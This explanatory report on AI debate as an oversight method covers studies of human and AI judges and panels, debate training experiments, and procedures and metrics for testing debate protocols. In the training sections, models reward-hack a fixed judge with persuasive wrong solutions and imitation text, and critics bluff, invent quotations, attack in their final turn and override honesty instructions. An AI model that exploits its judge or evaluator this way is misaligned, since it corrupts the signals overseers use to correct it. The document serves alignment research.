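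Among people who judged a debate alone, 38 of 92 (41.3%) were correct before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were correct after it. This gain is significant, but their final accuracy was only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. The consultancy group started 10 points higher, and its accuracy did not change significantly. Much of debate's advantage in improvement therefore reflects a lower starting point, and the 9-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance with groups of this size.

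The models began in a very different position, because many of them already knew the answers:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. Two other small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, also became less accurate, but not significantly. Gemma is the clearest case of a judge too weak for its debaters. It answered many questions correctly on its own, but switched to the opposite answer after a capable model argued for it.

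To compare the AI judges more closely with people, the researchers told half of them to hold a false general belief about the topic. People who started out wrong often corrected themselves after a debate, but most of these models did not. Accuracy among the misled judges fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 16.7% to 5.6% for GPT-5.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main exception, rising from 3.5% to 20.2%.

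A belief assigned by prompt is a poor substitute for one the model actually holds, though. The researchers told the models to answer from an assigned point of view but also to change their minds if they heard strong enough reasons, so a model that stuck to the false answer may have been following the first instruction. The claim in the study's title that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments is also too sweeping. When the researchers assigned beliefs this way and counted all the judges, debate significantly improved both GPT-4o (from 53.8% to 60.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3% to 60.1%).

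Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and works best when the debaters are stronger than the judge but not by too much. This fits the results with hidden stories, where AI judges started near chance and gained 28 points. It also fits Kenton and colleagues' finding that judges gained only when they were weaker than the debaters "but not too weak". But that study compared only four judges, so it doesn't show exactly where the useful range begins and ends.

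### Panels of judges

A builder might use several judges if one is unreliable. Voting appeared to increase the benefit of debate for human judges. Debate raised group accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5% with a simple majority vote, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted more.

Most of the simple vote's larger gain comes from arithmetic. If three independent judges are each right 47% of the time, their majority is right 45.5% of the time. If each is right 61% of the time, the majority is right 66% of the time. The majority gains 21 points while each judge gains only 14, because voting moves accuracy further from 50% in either direction. In the study, the people whose answers went into the votes were right about 61% of the time after the debate, so the simple vote was hardly better than a single judge. Confidence was more useful than the vote, since judges who were at least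 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time.

Letting groups of human judges discuss the debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Adding two AI models to the discussion did not significantly help either.

Discussion could make AI panels less accurate. The researchers gave three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different beliefs, so that the majority started with the wrong view in half of the panels. When the copies had to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% overall, and from 92.6% to 81.9% in panels whose majority started with the correct view. When agreement was optional, the judges behaved much like the agents in a consensus debate. Those who alone held the correct view gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those who alone held the wrong view corrected it only 17.7% of the time.

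Mixing models reversed this pattern. In panels of seven judges, using models from different developers, a correct minority gave way 11.1% of the time and a mistaken one 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly change final accuracy. On this evidence, the safest arrangement is to collect the verdicts separately and weight them by confidence, without asking the judges to agree.

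### What the debaters believe

A judge also depends on debaters arguing better for the truth than for a falsehood. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) examined where this advantage might come from. They used 145 questions without an agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas, and recorded which side each of four models consistently took. The models then argued both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

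All four were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. This supports the idea that lying is harder than telling the truth, but the advantage goes to the side the debater believes, whether or not it is true. If both debaters are copies of a model that believes the wrong answer, the copy defending that answer will be more persuasive.

The quality of the writing doesn't reveal which side a debater believes. GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same model and rated those that went against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Even when models could choose a side, they often argued for the judge's view instead of their own if the researchers had described a judge with opposing views.

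Speaking second was also an advantage in the study. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won more often than chance in all but one matchup. This is stronger evidence of an order effect in AI judges than the handful of detective debates, but it doesn't show that the judge forgot the earlier speech, because the second speaker also has one more chance to rebut and nobody can answer its last statement. Having both sides write each round simultaneously removes that advantage.

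### A few fact checks can do harm

A small experiment in 2026 found that judges that couldn't read the source did worse when they were allowed to check a limited number of the debaters' statements. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about invented countries, three times each. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, and neither could read the description of the countries. The judge could ask another model whether the description supported a particular statement, and that model answered yes, no or not addressed.

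The table shows how often the dishonest debater won:

| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Most of the larger judge's errors happened because the checker rejected a claim that was essentially true. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid but didn't mention a dispute, so the right reply was "not addressed". The checker answered "no", and the honest debater lost credibility over two unimportant words.

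The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. When the checker confirmed it, the judge took this as support for the debater's whole argument. With only one or two checks, a single misleading result can outweigh everything else in the debate.

The perfect score with 20 checks comes from only 39 debates. If the error rate were still 5.3%, as it was with five checks, a sample of that size would contain no errors about 12% of the time. The result is consistent with the idea that thorough checking eliminates errors, but doesn't establish it. The 70B judge also did very well with no checks, which suggests that the dishonest debater rarely made a convincing case. Checking might help the judge more against a more capable liar.

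A builder could reduce the second kind of mistake by making the debaters explain, before the judge checks a statement, what follows if it is true. The judge would then know whether the result of the check matters. Reducing the first kind requires a better checker, or a rule that lets the honest debater respond to the result before the judge decides.

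## Training debaters without teaching them to fool the judge

Debate was originally meant as a training method, and prompting existing models to argue doesn't show how it would work as one. A prompted debater might happen to write something that fools the judge, but training rewards every such success, so the debater learns to do it more and more often.

Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. Debate is supposed to prevent it, because an opponent can point out what the judge missed. But training also rewards the opponent for winning, so the opponent may learn to fool the judge too.

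### How the training loop works

In a typical setup, one model plays both sides:

1. As the proposer, the model answers a question and explains its solution.
2. As the critic, the same model reads the solution and writes an objection.
3. A judge, which doesn't change during training, reads both and decides whether the answer is right. It usually does this several times.
4. The proposer's reward *r* is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*.
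5. The training algorithm makes well-rewarded responses more likely in each role, and the loop continues with another question.

If six of eight verdicts favour the proposer, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of from examples to copy. Irving and colleagues expected the two roles to improve together, because each side starts against a weak opponent and faces a stronger one as the other side improves.

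No step in this loop uses the correct answer. The rewards depend on the truth only through the judge's verdicts.

### Why a fixed mistake becomes a target

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 20% of ordinary wrong ones, but 95% of wrong solutions written in a certain persuasive style. At first, only 1% of the model's solutions are wrong and written in this style, so a test of the judge would hardly reveal the problem. Suppose each update multiplies the share of each kind of solution by its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Real algorithms are more complicated, but they also tend to increase the share of solutions that earn more reward.

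| Updates | Right solutions | Persuasive wrong solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1% | 0.63 |
| 10 | 97% | 3% | 0.90 |
| 50 | 80% | 20% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 21% | 79% | 0.94 |

Training works well at first because right solutions earn far more reward than ordinary wrong ones. Once the ordinary wrong ones have disappeared, the only difference left is between right solutions, at 90%, and persuasive wrong ones, at 95%, so the persuasive wrong ones gradually replace the right ones. The reward rises throughout, so a developer who doesn't know the correct answers would see only progress.

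A critic can reverse this. If its objections lower the judge's acceptance rate from 95% to 60% for persuasive wrong solutions, and from 90% to 85% for right ones, right solutions earn more again. The judge can still make mistakes, as long as wrong solutions earn less than right ones. But the critic earns 1 − *r* whether its objection is true or false, so training also encourages it to make false objections that the judge believes.

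### The first attempts

In its Fall 2023 debate update, Anthropic described how it trained versions of Claude 2 to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Each debater wrote one statement in favour of an assigned answer, without seeing its opponent's statement. The debater's reward depended on how strongly the judge preferred its answer.

Anthropic also trained the judge, using the correct answers. After 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that trained on the same questions but saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. These figures average over the same debaters at each stage, so the gain came from training the judge. Stronger debaters had no clear effect on accuracy when the two sides were equally strong.

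A judge that keeps learning is harder to fool, because its training can correct the mistakes that debaters exploit. But that training requires correct answers, which developers won't have for the tasks where they most need debate. Anthropic suggested training the judge on tasks with known answers, then freezing it and training the debaters on a new task.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained Llama models to debate similar questions. They adapted Direct Preference Optimization, which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely. They also trained a calibrated judge, whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. Michael said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge in an earlier study had believed consultants about 90% of the time. With the new judge, debate was the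 only procedure in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

In both projects, the judge chose between two given answers, and the debaters argued for assigned sides. The results therefore can't show whether training on debates teaches a model to give better answers of its own, as the 2018 proposal intended.

### Training on mathematics problems

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Google DeepMind, August 2026) tested this using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

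The researchers compared three sources of reward. They measured accuracy against the correct answers in all three cases, but used those answers for training only in the third.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers, a gain of only about 2 points. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they note that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. There were also few training runs to compare, with three without a critic, four with one and only one with correct answers.

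The difference after the peak matters more. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as in the numerical example, and the judge's verdicts matched the correct labels less and less. With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak. This makes training with a critic safer, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

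One problem shows what the judge accepted. During the day, a boss puts letters numbered 1 to 9 on top of a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order, and the secretary always types the top letter. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many different orders could the secretary type the remaining letters in the afternoon?

Late in training without a critic, the model reasoned that each of the letters 1 to 7 might or might not remain to be typed, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. The judge accepted this, although a critic could have explained the mistake in two sentences. The model had assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch, but the secretary may have typed it before lunch, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and the correct total is 704.

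The model had also learned to fill its solutions with confident assurances and with text written as if by other participants in the debate. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions contained such imitation text. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations became more superficial and shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the model didn't develop the same habits, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

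Habits that fool the judge are especially dangerous because they work on many questions. When the researchers rewarded the model for correct answers, its reward rose much more on the training problems than on new ones. This gap was much smaller when the reward came from a judge. The researchers suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

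The researchers also checked whether training went in circles, as Irving and colleagues had feared, by pairing proposers and critics from different stages of training. They saw no clear cycles. The proposer kept improving against a fixed critic until training was about 40% complete, and the critic improved against a fixed proposer until about 25%.

Debate training was slower because half of each batch went to training the critic and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep it stable. But two less demanding remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the model learned to exploit the judge even faster. When solutions had to be written in numbered steps, performance peaked lower and declined faster.

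### The limit on the critic's words

These results depend on a limit on how much the critic can write. In preliminary runs without the limit, the critic's objections grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem. Longer arguments may already help untrained debaters, but here training taught the critic to exploit the judge's bias toward length. A critic that always wins makes debate useless for training, because right and wrong solutions earn the proposer the same reward.

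The researchers therefore limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for any excess. They think that with current models and protocols, hacking the judge is "the default outcome" of debate training unless developers restrict the players. The experiment supports debate only with a carefully chosen limit. Even with 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

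A word limit also restricts honest critics, but this does little harm if the critic can point to the error and the judge can check it. In one debate, the proposer had to find the minimum of an expression and evaluated it at a value the variables could never produce. The critic, limited to 100 words, identified the value and explained why it was impossible. The judge then confirmed this with a long calculation of its own.

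A subtle error is harder to explain in a short critique. Suppose a step in a proof fails only in a rare case, and showing this takes a page of calculation. An honest critic can name the step and the case but has to leave out the calculation. A dishonest critic can claim in one sentence that a sound step doesn't follow. The two objections look equally good to a judge that can't do the calculation itself.

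A weak judge therefore needs longer explanations, but these also make it easier to fool. The researchers regard this as an open problem and suggest looking for stronger judges or protocols that allow longer arguments without giving the critic new ways to exploit the judge.

### An extra reply for a weaker judge

A rebuttal from the proposer can give a weak judge more help. To test this, the researchers turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than fifty words, so it probably couldn't solve the problems itself.

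Without a critic, the model learned to exploit this judge very quickly. Adding a critic helped, and adding a rebuttal as well helped more, making the proposer nearly as accurate as it was with the normal judge and a critic. In preliminary experiments, the rebuttal gave no advantage with the normal judge because that judge was already robust.

Replies had made no measurable difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, probably because their untrained critics rarely raised false objections. With the weakened judge, the trained critics often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution, so the proposer had something to rebut. An automatic quotation check, like those used in debates about hidden texts, would catch the invented quotations.

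The rebuttals helped the judge focus on the mathematics, but they weren't a good example of honest argument, since the proposer learned to use emphatic formatting and to accuse the critic. The researchers treat the better verdicts as tentative support for extra rounds, but say they had hoped for different behaviour.

### When instructions conflict with rewards

The researchers also instructed the proposer to deceive the judge with convincing wrong answers. Its accuracy was much lower at first, but training raised it to a peak similar to that of the ordinary runs, with or without a critic. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

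Training also overrode instructions to be honest. The standard prompt included instructions to confirm correct solutions and raise only important errors. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Training with a prompt that forbade the critic from ever suggesting that the solution was correct led to the same behaviour. Developers therefore can't rely on a prompt to keep a critic honest if the reward favours attacking every solution.

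The critic still invented errors throughout training when the researchers told it to mislead the weakened judge, and the judge's verdicts got worse. Even so, the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

The researchers describe this as a relatively mild stress test. A deceptive goal learned in training could be much harder to remove than an instruction in a prompt, and they left that case for future work.

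### Rewarding the critic for the truth

If rewarding the critic with 1 − *r* encourages bluffing, developers could instead reward it whenever the judge reaches the right verdict. The critic would then have to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones. Developers need to know the correct answers to do this, so it would only work on practice tasks, but a critic might carry the habit over to other tasks.

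The researchers tried this with a fixed proposer. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict improved only slowly. The model evidently had more trouble persuading the judge than telling right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts were too random to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

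The critic's task is also harder because the judge rules only on whether the final answer is correct. A flawed derivation can still end in the right number, so exposing a flaw doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, and the judge may have to solve the problem itself.

### When accuracy rises but the judge gets worse

Another experiment in 2026 trained copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B to debate mathematics problems in front of a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer's accuracy rose during training and ended higher than without a critic. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a four-turn version, the critic first agreed with the proposer and then attacked in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

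The proposer's accuracy can rise even as the judge's verdicts get worse, because training depends on the difference between the rewards for right and wrong solutions. Suppose 80% of solutions are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct 84% of the time. The critic then gets better at persuading the judge to reject solutions, until the judge accepts only 40% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are now correct only 50% of the time, but a right solution still earns 0.3 more reward on average than a wrong one, so the proposer keeps learning to produce right solutions.

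A developer who wants only better answers could accept this for a while, but couldn't use the judge's verdicts to decide which answers to trust.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the different outcomes mainly to task difficulty. The Qwen model could solve most of the problems it was given before training, and its developers had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words), apparently to leave room for improvement. The Google DeepMind experiment used harder problems and more capable models. The critic also spoke last in that experiment's two-turn debates, so having the last word can't fully explain the Qwen critic's behaviour.

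The difficulty of the problems matters because a critic can win honestly only when the solution contains an error. If 95% of solutions are right, an honest critic can win at most one debate in twenty, and false objections are the only way to win the rest. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the proposer got about a quarter of the problems wrong even at its most accurate, so a critic could win honestly much more often. This also suggests that the incentive to raise false objections may grow as training succeeds and real errors become rarer.

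But the Qwen results come from one random seed, so another run might turn out differently. The two experiments also differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

### Whether the critic needs training

Developers could keep the critic from becoming aggressive by not training it. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, explored this in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). It used best-of-n selection to imitate training. Earlier researchers had used this method to make debaters more persuasive by keeping only their most convincing arguments. The model itself doesn't change, so researchers can vary the selection pressure on the proposer and the critic separately.

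Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 questions, which were programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and proofs in Lean. It also wrote 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored the results.

On the programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest reduced accuracy when there was no critic. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no further difference on any of the three tasks. Adding a rebuttal increased accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on the Lean proofs. Selecting the strongest rebuttals also made little difference.

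A follow-up analysis found that extra critiques helped mainly because the judge's scores could be averaged over them. Picking the strongest critique helped very little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. Someone building a debate system may therefore gain more from averaging scores over several ordinary critiques than from selecting the strongest one.

One of Arcadia Alignment's examples shows that a winning critique can be wrong about the details. A proposer gave a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a network. The simplest case that exposes the error is a walk that starts at the middle of three points connected in a line and has to reach both ends. The first step always reaches one end. After that, every two steps have a 50% chance of reaching the other end, so the average is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 steps, but the formula gives 6.

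The critique that completely convinced the judge said that the correct number was 4. A less successful critique calculated 6 and concluded that the formula happened to be right in this case. The winning critique therefore led to the right verdict with a wrong calculation. If a judge selects critiques without checking the arithmetic, it favours those that state a counterexample confidently, even if their numbers are wrong.

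Arcadia Alignment doesn't regard its results as conclusive. It used few questions, the debaters had no hidden reasoning, and the judge gave one-word verdicts in the main experiments. The questions may also have been too easy for a stronger critic to make a difference.

The Google DeepMind researchers reached the opposite conclusion and consider it essential to train both sides together. In their preliminary experiments, debates with a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic. They didn't publish detailed figures for these runs.

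The type of optimisation may explain the disagreement. Best-of-n selection can choose only among responses that the model already produces for a particular question. With reinforcement learning, a model can find a trick on one question and reuse it on thousands of others, and some tricks may exploit the weaknesses of a critic that never changes. An ordinary critic might therefore be good enough against the best of twenty solutions but not against a proposer that has learned to get past it over a whole training run. Testing this would require training proposers against both fixed and learning critics, with the same judge, problems and word limit.

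## How to test a debate protocol before trusting its verdicts

A debate can produce wrong verdicts because the critic adds nothing, because a correct claim gets lost, or because training has taught the debaters to exploit the judge. You can't tell from a single accuracy figure which of these failures occurred. The procedure below separates them, using questions whose answers the tester knows but hides from the models.

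### Start with the judge alone

The tester first runs the same questions under five conditions:

| What the judge sees | Compare with | Failure this exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Guessing | The judge already knows the answers, so debate would get credit for them |
| The question and a proposed answer | The question | The judge accepts answers just because someone offers them |
| The answer and its author's defence (consultancy) | The answer | One-sided argument makes the judge credulous |
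| The answer and one critique | The answer | The critic is no better than the judge |
| The full debate | One critique | Later speeches overturn verdicts that were right |

The proposed answers must be the same in every condition. Elasky and colleagues kept them fixed, so differences between their conditions came from the speeches rather than from one condition happening to get a better answer.

A consensus debate should also have to beat a vote that uses the same amount of compute. Three agents that answer once and then debate for two rounds write nine responses, so their debate should be compared with a vote among at least nine independent answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* cites a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues in which debate was no better than majority voting at reasoning when both used the same number of responses.

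The results apply only to the judge used in the test. When Elasky and colleagues replaced their Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, debate's advantage over consultancy on programming problems shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points of macro-F1, because the larger judge did much better after consultancy and about the same after debate. A builder who changes the judge should therefore repeat the comparison.

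### Look behind the average

Next, the tester swaps the order of the speeches to find verdicts that depend on position. Even simultaneous speeches have to appear in some order. Elasky and colleagues always put the critic's speech second, so we can't tell from their results how much of the speech's influence came from being last.

The tester then analyses the cases in which every debater is wrong. Many experiments assign one true and one false answer, so they can't contain such cases, but a real system will produce them. Elasky and Nakasako's judge did worst on these cases, but this barely showed in the average because both debaters were usually right.

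Finally, the tester records the verdict after every turn and counts changes in both directions. Asking one judge repeatedly could make it stick to its first verdict, so a fresh copy of the judge should read each partial transcript. The tester should also read the transcripts where the verdict changed. In one set of debates, Elasky and colleagues looked at solutions that both debaters considered correct and that the judge rejected only after the full debate. The judge had often invented its own counterexamples, and some contained arithmetic mistakes.

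### Plant a correct claim

Nobody appears to have published the direct test for buried claims outlined earlier, so this design is a proposal. It uses questions that the judge usually answers incorrectly alone but correctly after reading one decisive claim, such as a short calculation. The claim always appears in the first turn.

| Text after the claim | Compare with | What lower accuracy would suggest |
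|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text of increasing length | No further text | Length alone makes the judge lose the claim |
| One argument for the wrong answer | Irrelevant text | The argument itself persuades the judge |
| The same argument in six wordings | One argument | The judge counts repetition as new evidence |
| Six different arguments | Six wordings | Additional arguments persuade the judge further |

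The last three versions should have the same number of words, with irrelevant text added where needed. Otherwise, the tester could mistake an effect of length for an effect of repetition. Moving the claim to the last turn shows whether its position matters. After the verdict, the tester asks the judge for the best evidence on each side. If the judge leaves out the claim, it has probably lost track of it. If the judge mentions the claim but decides against it, the problem is how the judge weighs evidence.

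The honest debater should stay silent in one version of the test and defend the claim in another, to show how much the defence helps. The tester should also plant wrong claims, because a protocol that preserves every early claim would pass a test that used only correct ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that an argument introduced early and repeated often can anchor a discussion whether or not it is correct.

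In a consensus debate, the tester can give the claim to one agent and count how many agents state it after each round. A count for the whole group can understate how much individual agents lose. In Wan and colleagues' discussions, individual agents lost between 60.5% and 84.8% of the critical facts by the last round, more than the groups as a whole did.

The closest published experiment, *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had AI agents decide, without debating, whether a conference should accept a research paper. The agents could read the paper and its reviews. One detailed review supported the conference's actual decision, and several vague reviews opposed it. On 30 papers, four models followed the vague majority 28% of the time when there were two vague reviews, 53% with three and 62% with four. Putting the detailed review first made no clear difference.

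On the full set of 118 papers, agents disagreed with the conference's decision 31% of the time when they saw only the paper and 48% of the time when they also saw three vague reviews opposing that decision. The reviews therefore account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. A planted-claim test needs the same kind of baseline, measured without the planted claim.

This experiment shows that a growing number of weak opinions can outweigh a specific one. However, the reviewers didn't reply to one another, and the conference's decision may have been wrong. A second reviewer can also add new evidence, while a debater who repeats an argument does not.

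A remedy also needs to be tested on cases where the majority is right. When Xie and colleagues told the agents to decide independently, the agents followed the majority with vague reviews only 28% of the time. But they also became less likely to agree with a majority whose detailed reviews supported the conference's decision, with agreement falling from 99% to 91%. The instruction made the agents less willing to follow good reviews as well as bad ones.

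### Plant a flaw

The opposite test starts with a correct argument. The tester changes one step so that the conclusion no longer follows, and varies the number of sound steps around it, for example 10, 100 and 1,000. The tester then records whether the critic suspects a flaw, whether it names the right step, and whether the judge rejects the argument. If the critic names the right step and the judge still accepts the argument, the judge is the weak point. If the critic suspects a flaw but can't find it, the protocol may be vulnerable to obfuscated arguments.

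The judge must also see the original arguments, because a judge that objects to everything would otherwise seem to catch every flaw. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, DeepSeek-V3 reported errors in all 247 correct proofs it checked.

*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, has a scoring rule suited to testing a debate protocol. It planted one defect in each of 120 clean solutions. Half of the defects were wrong digits, and half misstated a rule or formula without changing any number. Four AI judges saw the defective and original versions of each step separately, and got credit only if they flagged the defective version and not the original. They labelled at most about a third of the misstated rules as errors, or just over half under a looser count.

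The flaw planted in a test debate should be one the judge can't look up. Xie and colleagues put a false procedural fact into a lawyer's argument but gave the AI judge the correct court record. Only 2.9% of rulings repeated the error. The judge may also have remembered some of the cases.

A dishonest debater would also choose flaws that are harder to find than the tester's. To create a flaw that neither debater can locate, the tester could reuse the factoring example with two large primes it chose itself, so that only the tester knows which intervals contain the factors. The rules would have to bar the quick test for primes. This covers only one kind of obfuscated argument, but a protocol that fails this test does not solve the problem.

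### Repeat the tests during training

Training changes what the debaters write, so a judge that passed at the start may fail later. The tester should repeat the procedure at regular intervals, using questions the debaters never train on.

Both debaters may be changing at the same pace, so a steady win rate doesn't show that training has settled. Pairing debaters from different stages of training, as the Google DeepMind researchers did, can reveal such changes. If a critic from later in training beats the same proposer more often than an earlier critic did, the critic is still learning.

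### Measuring the judge

Suppose a judge assesses 1,000 answers, of which 608 are right. A confusion matrix shows its verdicts:

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 547 | 118 |
| Judge rejects | 61 | 274 |

Researchers summarise these four numbers in several ways:

- Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts: (547 + 274)/1,000 = 82.1%.
- The false positive rate is 118/392 = 30.1%.
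- Macro-F1 averages one score for recognising right answers and one for recognising wrong ones. Each score is twice the number of correct verdicts of that kind, divided by the same number plus all the judge's errors. Here the scores are 1,094/(1,094 + 179) = 0.859 and 548/(548 + 179) = 0.754, with an average of 0.807.
- Youden's J is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted: 547/608 − 118/392 = 0.599. A perfect judge scores 1.
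- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the verdicts track the truth, from −1 to 1.

If TP and FP are the right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the right and wrong answers that it rejects, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN)/√((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

This gives 0.619 for the judge above. The next table compares it with three judges that ignore what they read:

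| Judge | Accuracy | False positive rate | Macro-F1 | J | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge above | 82.1% | 30.1% | 0.807 | 0.599 | 0.619 |
| Approves everything | 60.8% | 100% | 0.378 | 0 | 0 (by convention) |
| Approves 90% at random | 58.6% | 90% | 0.442 | 0 | 0 |
| Approves 50% at random | 50.0% | 50% | 0.494 | 0 | 0 |

The last three judges are equally bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Of the three, the one that approves everything has the highest accuracy, because most of the answers are right, and the one that approves half has the highest macro-F1. All three score zero on J and MCC.

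MCC still depends on how many answers are right. If the first judge kept the same error rates but 95% of the answers were right, its MCC would drop to about 0.39, while J would stay at 0.599. During training, such a drop could look like reward hacking even though the judge had not changed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* uses a falling MCC as its sign of reward hacking, but the problem is probably small there, because a rise from 65% to 75% right answers would lower this judge's MCC only from 0.62 to 0.60. Reporting the two error rates separately avoids the ambiguity.

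### The dispute over macro-F1

Elasky and colleagues reported their main results in macro-F1, and Julian Michael objected that this could favour debate. Judges tend to agree with a consultant, so they approve more answers after consultancy than after debate. Macro-F1 gives lopsided verdicts a lower score, even if the judge is only guessing in both cases. Michael calculated that a guessing judge would score 0.5 if it approved 50% of answers and 0.18 if it approved 90%. With an even mix of right and wrong answers, the second score should be 0.40, which is still lower than the first. He noted that earlier experiments could use accuracy because their debaters defended right and wrong answers equally often.

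Elasky and colleagues replied that their proposers choose their own answers and are often right, so a judge could score well on accuracy by always agreeing. In their example, an Opus judge that always agrees with the consultant gets 60.8% accuracy but only 0.378 macro-F1. The arithmetic is correct, but their actual Opus judge can't have always agreed, since they report a macro-F1 of 0.615 for it after consultancy.

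Their better argument was to calculate what guessing would score. With the larger Qwen models on code, the judge approved 79.0% of answers after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Guessing at those rates would give macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487. The difference in approval rates therefore explains about 1 of the 14 points that debate gained. Debate also scored significantly higher on Youden's J in all five pairings where it improved macro-F1.

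Michael was right that macro-F1 alone couldn't establish the result, but the result held up when checked. The choice of metric still affects how large the gain looks. For the same Qwen models, debate raised accuracy by 7.6 points but balanced accuracy (the average of the judge's accuracy on right and on wrong answers) by 14.3 points. A builder deciding how many verdicts to trust needs the accuracy figure, measured on the mix of right and wrong answers the system will face.

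### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a tester wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% when irrelevant text follows a planted claim. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the two versions use different questions, each needs

(1.96 × √(2 × 0.775 × 0.225) + 0.842 × √(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25))²/0.05² ≈ 1,094 cases

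Here 0.775 is the average of the two accuracies, and 1.96 and 0.842 come from the chosen error rates. Testing both versions on the same questions requires fewer questions, because differences in difficulty cancel out. If 10% of verdicts change from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, about 470 questions are enough.

A test of the false positive rate needs enough wrong answers, however many cases it has. If 80% of answers are right, 1,094 cases contain only about 219 wrong ones. The tester should include extra wrong answers, especially from cases where every debater is wrong.

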